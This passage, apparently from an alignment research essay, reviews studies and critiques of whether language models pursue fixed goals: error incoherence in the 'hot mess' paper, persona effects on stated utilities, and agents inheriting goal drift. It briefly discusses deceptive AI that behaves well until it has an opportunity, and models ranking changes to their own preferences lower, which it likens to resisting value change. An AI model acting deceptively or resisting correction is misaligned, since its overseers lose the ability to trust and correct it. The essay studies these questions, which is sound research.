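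Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer answers still had much higher error-incoherence, though the two groups were about equally accurate. Difficulty is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors. A model may also reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* similarly argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion.

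The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall, so where their error-incoherence rose, bias fell faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that works much like gradient descent. Bias again fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

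Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected. If variance makes up three quarters of a model's error, averaging three independent answers cuts the variance to a third, so it makes up half of the remaining error. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect capable AI to fail on complex tasks in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

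In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this measure has little to do with coherence in the usual sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never fails, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that in another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions. The smaller networks in the optimiser experiment had more bias because they lacked ability, so their errors are weak evidence about wrong goals.

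In replies under the post, the paper's authors concede part of this. One says that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and agrees that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. Another defends the main argument, saying that companies train their models to make fewer errors but put no meaningful pressure on how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance, so it is worth measuring which will dominate. This author thinks a system whose bad behaviour differs from one run to the next is less dangerous than one that reliably works towards the same bad outcome. The author also stresses that the link with task length is much more robust than the link with model size.

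Neither side's point makes the measure a test of whether a system has a fixed goal. A chess program that always plays to win may lose one game by blundering in the opening and another by blundering in the endgame. Its errors vary because its skill is unreliable, though its goal never changes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* likewise argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

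RobertM adds that the paper largely ignores systems that deceive their makers. According to the second reply, a deceptive system would consistently achieve an outcome we don't want, so its errors would appear as bias. This is true once the system acts on its goal. But if it behaved well until it had a good opportunity, tests like these would find few errors of either kind.

One of the paper's examples bears more directly on goals. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. Unlike a lost chess game, this inconsistency can't be explained by a lack of skill. A model that had a settled preference about disconnection and reported it openly would be unlikely to answer this way.

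### One goal across contexts

A wrapper-mind would keep the same goal even when someone asked it to be a different person. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer their questions as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. The same model can therefore produce two rankings that are only weakly related. This doesn't rule out a fixed goal underneath the personas, since an actor can also play different people without changing what he wants. But the ranking a model gives when it isn't assigned a persona might describe only its default persona.

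Smaller changes of role can also matter, and so can language. Khan and colleagues asked models to judge the cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, roles that they thought should make no difference. The ratings changed significantly for three of the six cultural dimensions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models usually came closer to a country's values in that country's language. This is compatible with the strong correlations Mazeika and colleagues report across languages, because an overall ranking can stay much the same while answers about cultural values shift.

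Models don't always play assigned roles well. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. A better prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. So changing a model's context can change its stated values without giving it the values the prompt describes.

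Unrelated material in the context seems to have much less effect. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions after long records of programming work and measured the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points. For GPT-4o-mini, the trend lines were nearly flat, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. This gives some support to the second property, although nothing in the programming records gave the model a reason to change its preferences.

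Mazeika and colleagues also asked how models rank future changes to their own preferences. If a model preferred one outcome to another, they described a future in which it had come to prefer the second. Larger models tended to rank such a future lower the more strongly they held the original preference. This resembles Gandhi's refusal of the pill, but the researchers note that it doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. Separately, they trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This isn't evidence against a wrapper-mind, because the change came from training and not from anything inside the model.

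*Utility Engineering* mostly measures what models say they prefer, whereas *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests whether agents keep to a goal while they work. Its agents ran a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and were told to maximise profits. Recent models mostly kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers had them start from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, the models often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

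Consistency within one task can therefore be strong and still depend on what is in the context. According to the paper, an agent that drifts may mistake a means for its main goal, while one that never drifts could pursue a harmful goal for longer.

In this experiment, the instructions told the model to maximise profits, but the record of another agent's behaviour was often enough to displace that goal. The profit goal therefore lacked the one-way control that a wrapper-mind requires. A defender of the wrapper-mind view could reply that the model had a different, unchanging terminal goal, such as continuing whatever pattern its context sets. But unless we could say in advance which pattern the model would follow, that goal would fit equally well whether or not the model drifted.
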